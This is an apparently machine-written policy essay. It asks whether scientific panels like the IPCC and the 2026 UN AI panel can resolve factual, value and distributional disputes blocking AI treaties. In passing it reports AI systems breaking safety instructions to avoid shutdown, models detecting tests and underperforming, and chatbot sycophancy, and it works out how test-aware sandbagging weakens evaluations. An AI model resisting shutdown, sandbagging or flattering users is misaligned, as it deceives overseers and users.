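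On balance, this seems to have worked for the IPCC. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that its approved summaries usually go unchallenged in the UN climate talks. But that makes the climate case count more heavily against premise 3, because an assessment can meet the conditions for influence fairly well and still leave its readers with good reasons to reject a demanding treaty.

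### Which cases support premise 3

Of the four cases, acid rain best supports the idea that reducing scientific disagreement helps countries reach agreement. Joint measurement reduced a dispute over the facts, and countries that had resisted cuts later accepted them. The ozone treaty also fits, because countries made much tougher commitments after 1988, shortly after new evidence of damage appeared.

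The climate negotiations contradict the strong claim that factual disagreement is the main obstacle. Governments came to agree on far more of the science, but they kept disputing how to share the burdens. The forest negotiations are evidence against any version of premise 3 that treats all knowledge alike, though they are compatible with a narrower version about cross-border harm.

The original Montreal Protocol doesn't fully support either side. Governments signed it before scientists had explained the Antarctic hole or confirmed a worldwide decline, so a treaty doesn't require full scientific consensus. But the governments did share a basic account of how CFCs could hurt them, and it is hard to imagine the treaty without that. The weak claim holds if "shared facts" means enough agreement to see a common danger. How much agreement is enough probably depends on the cost of acting, which was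 low for ozone.

These cases are also a biased sample. Governments tend to commission large assessments when they already expect to negotiate, so a treaty that follows an assessment may reflect an earlier willingness to cooperate. Researchers write more about famous successes than about problems that were never negotiated, and Dimitrov's study of a failure only slightly reduces this bias. The cases are not independent either, because many of the same governments and UN officials took part and the designers of the climate convention borrowed from the ozone agreements.

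Four cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The ozone treaty dealt with a well-understood shared harm, and it had few producers to regulate, affordable substitutes, payments to poorer countries and trade restrictions on countries that didn't join. Climate change was also a shared harm, but it involved far more polluters, higher costs and much weaker tools for paying or punishing countries. Comparing the two suggests that science was not enough for climate, but it can't show which of the other differences mattered most.

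## What experts disagree about on AI, and how far a panel can settle it

The environmental cases suggest that governments need to agree on enough of the science to see a common danger. For AI, the best guides to what experts agree on are the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, and the UN panel's preliminary report, from July. They help test premise 1, that states disagree about the facts, and premise 2, that a panel can reduce the disagreement.

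### How the two bodies work

Governments nominated advisers to both the first and second editions of the Safety Report but did not approve the text of either. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The team also publishes shorter updates between its yearly editions. The second update came out in November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). It reported that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks for their most capable models, a number that had more than doubled within the year (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

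Governments have a bigger role in choosing the UN panel's experts. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. They include two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia, and all serve in a personal capacity. They split into seven working groups, met weekly as a full panel and gathered in person in Madrid in April. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that they wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, according to UN Transcripts.

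The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claim "a broad consensus" in their *Preliminary Report* and add that nobody has to endorse every point. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that any member could challenge the wording or record that they couldn't support it, and that this dissent "stays visible" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The published report doesn't show who dissented or on what, though the dissent may have been visible to other members. Bengio said at the same meeting that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts, which suggests that its first report had no formal outside review like the IPCC's.

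| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Pace | Yearly, with shorter updates | Next annual report due for a UN meeting in May 2027, with briefs on single topics as needed |
| Dissent | Advisers to the first edition could register it | Members can register it during drafting, but readers see only a general disclaimer |

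The two assessments are not independent. Bengio helps lead both, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the Safety Report's account of the risks. A government that finds the same conclusion in both shouldn't treat it as two separate confirmations.

### What experts agree on, dispute and don't know

The table sorts the main questions by how the UN panel and its co-chairs describe them.

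| Question | Widely agreed | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | They have risen quickly | Whether progress will flatten, continue or speed up | What systems will be able to do in a few years |
| Cyberattacks | Leading models can find serious flaws in widely used software | No dispute set out | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs | No dispute set out | How large the added danger is |
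| Loss of control | No method guarantees that an AI agent will follow instructions | Whether AI that does AI research will set off runaway progress | How likely a disaster is |
| Jobs | Effects differ between groups of workers | Whether AI has already reduced hiring | What the lasting effect will be |
| Productivity | AI speeds up some well-defined tasks | How much whole economies will gain | Whether gains on single tasks will add up |

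**Capabilities.** Experts agree most about what AI systems have already done. In February the Safety Report found that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably do some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). The same systems still failed at some simple-looking tasks. The UN panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026.

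Forecasts can differ widely even when people accept the same measurements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. An agent that can do a job that takes a person ten hours would need four doublings to reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That would take 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one, so a three-month difference in doubling time moves the date by a year.

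The larger dispute is over whether the trend will last. At the launch, Bengio said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of one. Others expect exponential progress to continue. Some people in AI companies think systems that can design better successors could be 18 months to two years away. Bengio called himself "agnostic" about this.

**Misuse.** The evidence on cyberattacks is unusually concrete. The UN panel reports that one advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Mozilla used AI to help find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use the same ability to break into systems before anyone fixes the flaws. The panel says the balance between attackers and defenders will depend partly on how quickly defenders adopt AI,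 but it doesn't estimate which side will benefit more.

Experts seem to agree that AI is increasing the risk from biological weapons, but they know much less about how large the risk is. The panel says that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but that the extent of the danger and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". This is a serious gap for anyone designing a treaty, because governments might reasonably choose very different rules if AI raised the number of people able to make such a weapon from 1,000 to 1,100 than if it raised the number to 100,000.

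**Loss of control.** The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and reports that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Bengio told the General Assembly that scientists don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably follow instructions. He linked the problem to automation, because an agent can't save much labour if someone has to check it every five minutes.

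Experts can agree that nobody has solved the problem and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is. One may expect a solution in time, while another may expect AI to improve too fast for that. According to the panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further. The panel gives no probability of a disaster, which determined whether restraint was worthwhile in the two-state game.

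Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent in relative terms. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The UN panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the panel doesn't say whether the Danish result also holds for the youngest workers, so part of the difference could come from comparing different groups.

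Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more. In the most cautious estimates the panel cites, AI raises total factor productivity (the output that extra labour and capital can't explain) by less than 1 percent over ten years. Middle forecasts put GDP 5 to 7 percent higher after a decade, though one of these dates from 2023. In a scenario where machines can do almost everything, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

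The panel also reports a recent survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters with strong records. The median economist expected American productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, or by 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advanced rapidly. In its main text, the panel describes the 1.2 percent as AI's own contribution, but its footnote gives the figure as total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. If the footnote is right, the median economist expected rapid progress in AI to add only about 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points a year.

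Most of the disagreement in the survey remained when the experts considered the same scenario for AI progress, so they were mainly divided over how the economy would respond. This is evidence against Bengio's claim at the launch that economists usually disagree because they have different pictures of where AI is heading. Even if a panel could settle how AI capabilities will develop, much of the economic dispute would remain.

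### The gaps that the panel admits

At the end of its report, the panel lists examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". On employment, it says that research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects". It can't say whether faster work on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies. The list also includes biological and chemical misuse and AI's environmental impact, global supply chain, and effects on culture and society. The panel found dozens of types of rules and standards for AI, but calls the evidence that they work "thin".

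This list omits loss of control and the future speed of AI progress, although the panel discusses both elsewhere and presents the list as incomplete. These are probably the two questions that matter most for an agreement to limit frontier AI. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it also leaves out the military side of chemical and biological weapons. Governments can't expect any help from the panel on those military subjects.

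### Do states disagree, or only experts?

Premise 1 requires that states, not just experts, disagree about the facts. Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the panel's work, and that members from every region had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on the great majority of issues.

This is a co-chair's account of her own panel, whose scientists don't speak for their governments. It still counts against the idea that American, Chinese and Russian officials disagree because their experts interpret the evidence differently. Disputes over whether AI progress will plateau or how AI will affect jobs seem to divide researchers within countries at least as much as they divide one country from another.

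Expert disagreement could still hold back a treaty, either because governments pick the experts they like or because they are unsure whom to believe. But neither assessment measures what governments believe, and limited scientific consensus doesn't prove that disagreement is why they haven't signed one.

### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere with their own instruments, but AI developers control access to their most advanced systems. The UN panel says that government experts mainly see the test results that companies choose to share. Companies also use some systems internally before anyone outside can try them.

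Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can't distinguish between the leading models once nearly all of them get almost every answer right. Models may also have seen the answers during training, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how they would handle a new problem. Researchers can keep their questions secret or have models carry out realistic tasks, but both need constant work, and realistic tasks are expensive.

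A more unusual difficulty is that some models can tell when researchers are testing them. They could then perform worse on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed them to or because of how they had learned to behave. This can greatly weaken the evidence from the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can plan a serious cyberattack. Their test detects the ability 90 percent of the time when it is there and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability drops to about 9 percent.

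Suppose a model with the ability has an even chance of recognising the test and holding back. The test will then find the ability only 45 percent of the time, and after the same clean result there is a 35 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Researchers are trying to get around this by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, which requires much deeper access than an ordinary user has.

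AI also changes faster than the research on it. Bengio said studies of employment take one or two years, by which time companies have released more capable systems. Even the UN panel, which worked very quickly, published in July with figures that ended in May. During June, the US government had made Anthropic disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. A yearly report can describe a trend well and still be out of date on the systems officials are arguing about.

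Finally, many disputes are about AI systems that don't exist yet. Climate science also depends on forecasts, but researchers can check their models against past temperatures, and carbon dioxide will trap heat in the same way next year. For AI systems that outperform people at AI research, there is no record of past behavior to check forecasts against. AI researchers can, however, repeat an experiment on a model thousands of times, whereas climate scientists have only one planet. This helps a great deal with existing models, but less with future ones, which may have new abilities and may behave differently under test.

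### The evidence dilemma

These difficulties create what both AI assessments call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early have to rely on thin evidence, but those that wait for better evidence may act too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable". At the launch, Bengio advised making decisions that would hold up whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates.

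A small example can show what the choice depends on. Suppose precautions cost 2 and would prevent a harm of 10. Two governments agree that there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. If they wait a year, they will know for certain. Let *r* be the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm happens before they find out. The expected costs are:

- act now: 2
- wait: 0.3 × [10*r* + 2(1 − *r*)] = 0.6 + 2.4*r*

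Acting now is better than waiting only if *r* is above about 0.58. A government that expects slow progress and puts *r* at 0.4 will wait, while one that expects fast progress and puts it at 0.8 will act now. They agree on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be, and disagree only about timing. A panel could resolve their dispute by estimating *r*, but *r* depends on how fast AI will progress, which is one of the things experts know least about.

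Governments can also reduce the loss from a false alarm. Suppose a flexible agreement let them drop the precautions after a year if the danger turned out not to be real, cutting that loss from 2 to 1. The expected loss from acting now would fall to 1.3, and acting would be better whenever *r* was above about 0.29. Both governments would then act, although neither had changed its mind about the science. This supports Koremenos and colleagues' case for flexible agreements. Such an agreement works only if states can reverse the precautions and a one-year pause doesn't let a rival take a lasting lead.

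### Did the UN panel smooth over its disagreements?

The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel delivered a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. They want it to explain what counts as consensus, set out competing views with the reasons for each, and use standard terms for its confidence in a finding. The IPCC already does much of this. Tucker and colleagues don't oppose the project, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

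The criticism is only partly fair on economics, where the panel gives a wide range of forecasts and some reasons why they differ. The criticism is stronger on the future of AI. The panel describes a path from today's agents to "self-improving" systems and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles, but gives no probabilities and doesn't set out the case for a plateau. A reader would learn more about that disagreement from Bengio's answers to journalists than from the report.

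Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but bases many of its claims on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They cite the doubling time for software tasks, though that example is debatable because the best-known estimates come from METR, a research organisation that isn't an AI developer. The complaint fits the cyber findings better, since several come from Anthropic's tests of its own model.

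Ressa defended the report before its critics published, telling the General Assembly and the press that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said forty people from different backgrounds had to agree, so the most contested findings needed the most evidence, and what remained was "the minimum we all agree on". She also said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it recommended no policies. Bengio added that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

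A shared minimum can help in a negotiation. In the two-state game, restraint became possible once both states believed the probability of disaster was above 20 percent, even if one put it at 30 percent and the other at 70. If a panel could establish that the probability was above the threshold for restraint, it could safely leave the exact figure unsettled. The UN panel's minimum doesn't include a probability, so governments can accept it and still disagree about whether the risk is high enough to justify restraint.

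With the image of a floor, Ressa also assumes that the findings left out were more alarming than those that stayed in. Some probably were, but a rule that removes contested claims should also remove contested reassurance, such as the view that AI progress is about to slow. Without a record of members' disagreements, readers can't tell whether the consensus understates or overstates the risks. The short deadline is a better excuse for not providing that record, since forty strangers with a month and a half to write had little time to document their disputes properly. They will have much more time before the 2027 report.

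### Which disputes a panel could close

How much a panel can do about a dispute depends on what kind of evidence is missing.

| What is missing | Examples |
|---|---|
| A careful review of existing studies | Whether AI tutors help pupils learn; why studies of employment in different countries disagree |
| Access to developers' systems and data | What unreleased models can do; how well safeguards work; how people use AI in their jobs |
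| Time | Whether AI progress will slow down; whether productivity gains will spread; whether people can control future systems |

A review works best when studies appear to conflict but are about different things. In an experiment the UN panel describes, nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. An ordinary chatbot improved their practice scores by 48 percent, and an AI tutor that gave hints and worked step by step improved them by 127 percent. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutor reduced this harm. These results could support both the claim that AI helps pupils and the claim that it harms them. A panel can settle much of that argument by showing which kind of AI each study tested and whether the study measured practice or lasting knowledge.

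A panel can't learn what companies haven't published by reading more papers. Ressa said the gaps in the evidence were mostly about "access and standards". She wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access that protects users' privacy, so that they could measure AI's effects on work instead of guessing. Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings could also check whether a clean result on a test for dangerous abilities was genuine. The UN panel can describe the need for such access, but governments would have to require it or companies grant it. Even then, the results would apply only to the models examined, and a developer's next model might behave differently.

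Even good data could not yet settle some disputes. Economists explain that a powerful technology might do little for productivity at first because firms have to retrain workers and reorganise before they benefit. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised their output. People who expect AI to transform the economy and people who expect it to disappoint can therefore both predict weak productivity figures now, and the figures won't show who is right until firms have had time to adapt.

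The panel can only partly settle whether AI progress will slow down. It can assess developments sooner by publishing briefs during the year, and it can correct people who misread the existing trend. But another good year for AI would not rule out a plateau the year after. Researchers also can't fully test how to control a system that nobody has built.

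## Disagreement over values when the facts are shared

Governments may want different things even if the UN panel's report gives them the same knowledge. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the report in July 2026, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

Two states have a value dispute if they accept the same probabilities and still rank the outcomes differently. States in a distribution problem also prefer different outcomes, but because of what each would receive. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine the states trading places. Canada and the United States would probably each start arguing for the share the other now claims in the salmon dispute, while two governments that disagree about censorship would probably keep their opinions.

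### The same risk, weighed differently

In the two-state game, each state received 3 if both held back, 1 if both raced, and 5 if it raced alone, and a disaster reduced each state's payoff by 10. Suppose both states now accept that the probability of disaster, *p*, is 0.5, but state A still puts the harm, *L*, at 10 while state B puts it at 3.

| Choices | Payoff to A (*L* = 10) | Payoff to B (*L* = 3) |
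|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only the other state races | −5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | −4 | −0.5 |

If B restrains, A does best by restraining too. But B gets 3 if both restrain and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 if it races while A restrains, so it races. A can work this out, and since it would get −4 by racing and −5 by restraining, it races as well. Further research confirming that *p* is 0.5 would not change either side's choice.

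A state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone when *pL* is greater than 2. A's threshold for *p* is therefore still 0.2, while B's is about 0.67. Their different values lead to different preferences only when *p* is between those two figures. If a panel showed that *p* was 0.8, B would also be willing to restrain itself if it trusted A. But if B put the harm *L* below 2, it would race even if disaster were certain.

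*L* depends partly on facts. Scientists can try to estimate how many people a disaster would kill, but not how much those deaths should count against faster growth. Suppose A and B expect the same damage, but B gives it 30 percent of the weight A does. If a panel showed that the damage would be twice as large as they had thought, *L* would rise to 20 for A and 6 for B. B would then get only 2 by racing alone, so it would prefer mutual restraint even though its values had not changed.

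Even at *L* = 3, B would gain from an enforceable treaty, because it gets 3 if both restrain and −0.5 if both race. Any penalty above 0.5 for racing alone would remove its reason to cheat. A deeper dispute over values could rule out even that treaty. If B valued rapid progress so much that mutual racing was worth 5 to it before counting the risk, it would get 3.5 from a race and have no reason to sign.

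### Where governments' priorities differ on AI

**Catastrophic risk and growth.** India's 2025 AI governance guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution, all else being equal. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Neither document says what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for growth. India's government may care more about growth than European governments do, or it may think a catastrophe is less likely. It may also want growth more because India is poorer, in which case a European government in its position might choose the same policy.

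**Free expression and state control of information.** China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for AI systems to protect free speech. It also calls for the government to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", which gives officials some influence over the models' output. This is probably the clearest value dispute of the four, since it is hard to think of a finding about AI that would settle it.

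**Individual rights and collective security.** The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a specific terrorist attack. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows equipment that identifies people in public if it is needed for public security and marked by signs. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that states use solely for national security, which narrows the contrast.

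**Present and future harms.** Governments with identical forecasts could still disagree about how much weight to give present and future harms. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that doesn't share human goals. India's guidelines call for a way of assessing risks that reflects evidence of real harm in India. Suppose a disaster 30 years away would cause a loss of 10. A government that treats future harm the same as present harm puts *L* at 10. One that discounts the future by 4 percent a year puts it at 10 ÷ 1.04³⁰, or about 3.1. If *p* is 0.5 and the gains from racing arrive now, the first government would restrain itself if its rival did, and the second would race.

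These documents are only weak evidence of value disputes, because they show governments' priorities but not how likely governments think different outcomes are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes "divergent regulatory philosophies" across jurisdictions, but these can come from different forecasts. It would be more informative to ask each government what finding would make it change its policy. If a government could name one, its disagreement with its rivals would be partly factual.

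### Whether more science can make a value dispute worse

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that research often intensifies disputes over values. Complex subjects have so many sound findings that each side can assemble a set that supports its position, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". Each side can do this without lying or misreading a study, because no one can add up all the relevant facts and everyone has to select.

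Governments could accurately quote the UN panel's own report in support of opposing policies. A government that wants strict rules can cite the laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, while one that wants fast deployment can cite the AI screening programme in India that helped save thousands of patients from preventable blindness.

Sarewitz also thinks scientists' training can align them with particular values. In 2001, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A crop geneticist dismissed the paper because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studied how genes spread between plants accepted that it had flaws but thought the first half was well supported. By Sarewitz's account, each judged the paper by the standards of their own field, and scientists in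 the two fields care about different things. Adding disciplines to a panel may therefore bring in more values as well as more knowledge.

His third claim is that uncertainty tends to grow as the political stakes rise and more institutions become involved. For more than a decade, estimates of how fast water moved through the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada stayed between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year. The US Department of Energy, which wanted the site to go ahead, paid for the research. Outside reviewers pushed it to dig a tunnel and take samples, and seven independent experts then put the range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. The new range made the argument harder to settle, but it also seems to have exposed a mistake that suited the department. An AI panel could likewise be doing its job well even if it made governments less certain.

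Sarewitz concludes that politics has to settle the underlying values before science can help much. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on who had won more votes in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, but machines had failed to record a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount later showed either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. Statisticians could not have settled for everyone which ballots should count, but the courts ended the dispute in 36 days and most people accepted the result.

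The comparison is less helpful for AI, because no court can impose a decision on the United States and China. Governments would also find it hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk before they knew roughly what each level would cost.

It is also hard to show that research made any particular dispute worse. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) points out that the American political fight over global warming was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government research. But governments spend more on research when a subject is controversial, and the fight might have been just as bitter without the money. In the acid rain talks, by contrast, joint measurements helped persuade reluctant countries. Sarewitz himself calls the Montreal Protocol the most obvious candidate for a success, though he doesn't credit science alone.

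### When information settles an issue

Science helps more with some political questions than with others. Pielke (2007) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Values*, a chapter of *The Honest Broker*. In "tornado politics", people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is heading and how fast. In "abortion politics", the same people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. They may use scientific information, but mostly to defend views they already hold. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) concludes that science can resolve uncertainty "but not conflicting values", and suggests that scientists often mistake climate change for a case of tornado politics.

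How much governments' values differ on AI depends on the risk. Preventing terrorists from making biological weapons is close to tornado politics, because nearly every government wants the same outcome. State control of what chatbots say is much closer to abortion politics, where the disagreement is over values. Limits on frontier AI are probably somewhere in between, since governments all want to avoid a catastrophe but may accept different levels of risk to get the benefits.

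A review of Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008) objects that new knowledge can move an issue from one category to the other. For example, people once treated burning a lot of carbon as a private choice, but climate science showed that it harms others. The reviewer also thinks experts can sometimes calm a value dispute by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock report of 1984 proposed limiting experiments on human embryos to the first 14 days. Both sides could accept this limit, although biology alone could not have shown that an embryo's moral status changes on day 14. A scientific panel might similarly propose a workable limit for AI training, but the UN panel could not, because its rules bar it from prescribing policy.

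### How many value disputes are really about facts?

People who appear to disagree about values may instead expect different results. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage may both want to help poor workers but disagree about how many jobs it would destroy. Similarly, a government that opposes limits on AI may sound as if it cares little about safety when it believes that the limits would not work or that the danger is remote. If so, governments could learn more from a panel than one would expect from their speeches.

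Researchers can test whether a disagreement is about values by holding the facts fixed and seeing whether it persists. Surveys about genetically modified (GM) food came close to doing this. Sarewitz reports that in many European countries, a majority said they would not buy GM food even if it were known to be safe, good for the environment and cheaper. Their opposition therefore came less from measured risk than from worries about secretive decisions, the motives of multinational companies, and the effects of globalization and GM crops on European farming. Some of these worries also raise factual questions, such as how a crop affects small farms, which researchers can study but food safety assessments don't cover.

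One could similarly ask governments whether they would limit frontier AI if they were sure that the probability of disaster was 10 percent. They have little reason to answer honestly, since admitting they would accept a high risk might make them look reckless, and promising restraint might lose them bargaining power. Without honest answers, the best guess is that disputes over risk and growth contain a lot of hidden factual disagreement, while disputes over speech contain much less.

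Scientific arguments can also stand in for political ones. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this is a bad way to have a political debate, partly because often only credentialed experts can take part. Diplomats have a similar incentive to use science as cover, because saying the evidence is weak is easier than saying their government would rather take the risk.

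### Values in the panel's own choices

A panel that refuses to recommend policies still has to make value judgements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but measurement alone can't show whether child abuse images are more pressing than a possible loss of control. It describes its analysis as "balanced", meaning free of undue optimism or pessimism, but what counts as undue depends partly on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It also warns that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability, which some UN member states may not see as a danger.

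The scientists make most of these choices without governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel's leaders to write its rules. This protects the panel from political pressure, but it also means that governments that dislike its priorities had less say in choosing them.

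The panel's definition of AI has already caused a dispute. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares that definition with three earlier ones.

| Definition | Where a system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Systems are "designed to operate" with some level of it |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it |
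| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some level of it |
| UN panel, 2026 | Objectives not mentioned | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The UN panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build them. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He says companies strengthened this habit in training and released the products anyway, because their business depends on keeping users engaged. If governments think chatbots developed sycophancy on their own, they may be slower to hold the companies responsible.

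Salvaggio goes too far when he says the people responsible are effectively absent from the report. He quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, and the report also says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards. There is also a technical reason not to say that humans define every objective, because a trained system can pursue aims that nobody wrote down. A panel could help establish how often this happens, but whether a company should be liable for behaviour it didn't intend is a question of values.

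Salvaggio wants the panel to follow the IPCC, which attributes global warming to human activity without losing its scientific neutrality. The IPCC does show that a scientific body can name causes, but Hai's study of its approval sessions suggests that governments may then fight over which of them are blamed in the findings.

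## Disputes over gains and costs when the risk assessment is shared

Governments can accept the same estimate of a risk and fear the outcome equally, yet still fail to sign an agreement because each wants the others to make the concessions. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's 2026 high-level week, up from three in 2017. In November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where speakers also argued about who should have computing power, who should pay for damage, and who should be able to switch off a foreign model.

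### Agreeing to cooperate but not on the terms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states often agree on what they want to avoid but disagree about what to do instead. He studied the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and observing the earth from space. For example, two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals. Both want to divide the spectrum, but each wants the larger share. Engineers can show them that the interference is real, but this doesn't give either country a reason to accept a smaller share.

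Many divisions of the radio spectrum are efficient, meaning that no state could do better without another doing worse. Krasner thought most disputes in global communications were about which efficient outcome to choose (which point on the "Pareto frontier"), and that power usually decided them, more than information or knowledge did. Where states disagreed on basic principles and one side was much stronger, they made no common rules and the stronger states "simply" did what they pleased. States did make common rules where power was more even and none could solve the problem alone.

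AI has elements of both situations. The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, but it can't protect itself on its own from a disaster caused by an AI system built elsewhere. A shared danger therefore gives it a reason to bargain with China, but not a reason to accept China's terms.

### Why a long future makes states hold out

Fearon (1998) adds in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states may take longer to agree when they care more about the future. Nearly every attempt to cooperate involves bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. Caring about the future helps with enforcement, but it also gives a state more to gain from holding out for better terms, since it expects to live with them for a long time.

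Suppose two states can choose between two agreements to restrain AI, either of which would hold once signed. Agreement A gives 4 a year to state 1 and 2 to state 2, and agreement B does the reverse. Until they choose, they race and each gets 1 − 10*p* a year, where *p* is now the yearly probability of a disaster in which each loses 10. Both states prefer their less favoured agreement to the race, but each hopes the other will give in. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose from delay until one concedes.

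Let *r* be the rate at which states discount the future, so that at *r* = 0.1 a gain next year is worth about 10 percent less than the same gain now. A state that holds out gets 1 − 10*p* instead of the 2 it could have had by conceding, so waiting costs it 1 + 10*p* a year. If its rival gives in, it gains an extra 2 a year from then on, which is worth 2/*r*. Waiting is exactly worth the cost when the rival's rate of conceding, λ, satisfies

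λ × 2/*r* = 1 + 10*p*, so λ = *r*(1 + 10*p*)/2.

The state would keep waiting if its rival were more likely to concede, and would give in at once if its rival were less likely to. Each state therefore concedes at a rate of *r* when *p* is 0.1 and 3*r* when *p* is 0.5. Since either state can end the stand-off, it lasts 1/[*r*(1 + 10*p*)] years on average.

| Discount rate | Average stand-off at *p* = 0.1 | Average stand-off at *p* = 0.5 |
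|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| 5 percent a year | 10 years | 3 years 4 months |

When the states share alarm about the risk, their stand-off is shorter, but their dispute over A and B does not change. Whatever the value of *p*, each state gains 2 a year by getting its own way, and each is equally likely to win.

The stand-off also cancels out the expected gain from winning it, so on average each state does no better than if it had conceded immediately and received 2 a year. Tossing a coin between A and B at the start would have given each an average of 3. The same holds at both *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, because the shorter stand-off is more dangerous while it lasts.

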